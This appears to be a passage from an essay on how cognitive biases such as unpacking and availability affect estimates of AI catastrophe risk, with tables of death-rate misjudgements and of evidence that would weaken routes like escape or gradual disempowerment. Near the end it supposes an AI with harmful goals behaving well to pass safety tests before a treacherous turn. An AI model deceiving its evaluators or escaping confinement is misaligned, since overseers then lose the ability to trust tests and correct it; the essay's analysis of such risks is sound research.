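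Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation. They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Natural causes" and "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" describe the same deaths, but people who read the longer description give a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. In their theory, people weigh the support for a hypothesis H, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, against the support for its alternative A:

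judged probability of H = support for H / (support for H + support for A)

Unpacking H brings more of its possible forms to mind and increases its support, while unpacking A makes H seem less likely.

A possible objection is that people take a detailed description as a hint. If a researcher mentions cancer, they may infer that cancer is important. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of their own telephone number. People could not take that number as a hint from the researchers, but the average estimates for the different numbers still added up to more than 100%.

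Suppose that, for some person, "AI causes a catastrophe" has 1 unit of support and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" has 9, so the person judges the probability of catastrophe to be 10%. If a list of escapes, releases, misuse and gradual takeovers doubles the support for catastrophe, that probability rises to 18%, although the person may have learned nothing about how likely any of these events is. A list of ways to avoid catastrophe might then double the support for the other side and return the judgement to 10%.

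This is a good reason to list the ways AI could go well alongside the ways it could go badly, as one of Sotala's readers asked him to do in 2016. It may also help to ask for a frequency instead of a probability, such as how many of 100 similar worlds would suffer a catastrophe, since Tversky and Koehler found that the effect was weaker for frequencies.

Psychologists have since studied unpacking for decades in many areas. It tends to make a danger seem more likely, though a list of far-fetched examples might well make it seem less likely. An unpacked estimate is also not always too high, since a list can remind people of a route they had forgotten.

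### Dramatic dangers and ordinary ones

People often judge how probable something is by how easily they can imagine it, a mental shortcut described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. For instance, they may judge a politician's chance of losing an election by thinking of ways he could lose support. A vivid story and a list of routes both make disaster easier to imagine, but the story does this for only one route.

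Slovic and colleagues describe research in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated how many people in the United States die each year from various causes. The researchers gave them the figure for motor vehicle accidents as a guide.

| Cause of death | Estimated deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 564 | 99 |
| Homicide | 5,582 | 18,860 |
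| Stroke | 7,109 | 209,100 |
| Diabetes | 1,476 | 38,950 |

The participants thought that homicide killed almost as many people as stroke, which killed 11 times as many. In general, they overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from unspectacular ones that kill one person at a time. Two newspapers showed the same bias, publishing about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease. This coverage may explain the participants' estimates, though newspapers may also report what people already consider important.

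AI risks could easily produce the same pattern, with a machine uprising in place of homicide and a slow loss of influence in place of diabetes. Experts who warn about a remote danger can't control which version becomes famous. In the 1970s, leading biologists said that laboratories might accidentally release dangerous new organisms. According to one account of the controversy, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received", and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

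Adding more routes can correct for too much focus on one famous story, but it also requires people to judge many small probabilities, which they do badly. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. They were right only 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. This is a warning against dismissing a route just because it feels like a one-in-a-thousand chance, although the task in the experiment differs from forecasting a catastrophe.

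A long list of routes can therefore make the total risk estimate too high, through the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, or too low, if the estimator confidently dismisses routes that nobody knows much about. Dividing the possibilities into routes of roughly similar size and listing good outcomes in equal detail reduce some of these problems, but the estimate still needs evidence about the routes.

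### Whether anyone can refute a growing list

A critic who refutes one route to catastrophe may then face two new ones. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* identifies several dozen scenarios, and nobody can rule out a further one that has not been specified. The critic may reasonably suspect that no evidence could count against such an argument.

Engineers collect evidence about how likely a nuclear reactor accident is, even though they can't prove that every route to one is closed, and the same can be done for AI catastrophe. Most importantly, people should lower their estimates when a route turns out to be impossible. If someone puts the total risk at 20%, and 4 points of that come from a scenario that could not happen together with any of the others, ruling it out should lower the total to about 17%. If they stay at 20% and name another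 route, they need evidence that the other route is more likely than they thought.

New routes don't always justify a higher total either. A careful forecaster sets aside some probability for routes nobody has thought of yet. If this reserve is 5% and somebody describes a new route with a probability of 2%, the forecaster can take the 2% from the reserve and leave the total unchanged. A forecaster without a reserve should raise the total. The experiments with the car suggest many people's reserves are too small.

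*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an exception, because refuting one route in its argument barely changes the total risk. The book therefore needs separate evidence for its claims that a superintelligence would have harmful goals and be strong enough to win.

The objection has less force against Sotala's maps, which give no probabilities. Sotala claims only that the routes are possible, and a critic can answer that claim by showing that one of them isn't. The objection is strongest when someone uses the length of a list as evidence that disaster is likely.

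Barrett and Baum hoped that models like theirs would help people see which early events to watch for. For each of the main routes, it is possible to say what would make it less likely:

| Route | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Companies keep their computers fully occupied, and software improves in small steps |
| Intelligence explosion | The feedback loop stays well below its threshold even as AIs do most of the research |
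| Escape | Confinement holds when outside experts test it with the most capable AIs |
| Release for profit | Firms keep human approval for important decisions even when this loses them business |
| A narrow tool that helps design a virus | In controlled trials, novices with AI do no better at laboratory work than novices without it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Governments still respond to voters after most people's work has lost its economic value |

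Some of this evidence already exists for the hardware overhang. The incidents of 2026 also make it harder to dismiss the possibility of an escape. Evidence of gradual disempowerment may come too late to be useful, because people may no longer have enough influence to reverse the change once most work has lost its value.

The shared premise of harmful goals is the hardest to test, because an AI planning a treacherous turn would behave well at first. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI has harmful goals, such an AI would pass a safety test 90% of the time, and an AI with good goals would always pass. After a pass, the chance of harmful goals is still about 18%. If the test instead caught half of the AIs with harmful goals, a pass would lower the chance to about 11%.

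In the example with four connected routes, passing the weaker test lowers the estimated total risk from 18.75% to about 17%, and passing the better one lowers it to about 10%. The result of a single good test of the AI's goals would therefore change the estimate more than blocking any one route would. Only an AI with harmful goals can fail the test in this example, so a failure would raise the estimate to 94%.
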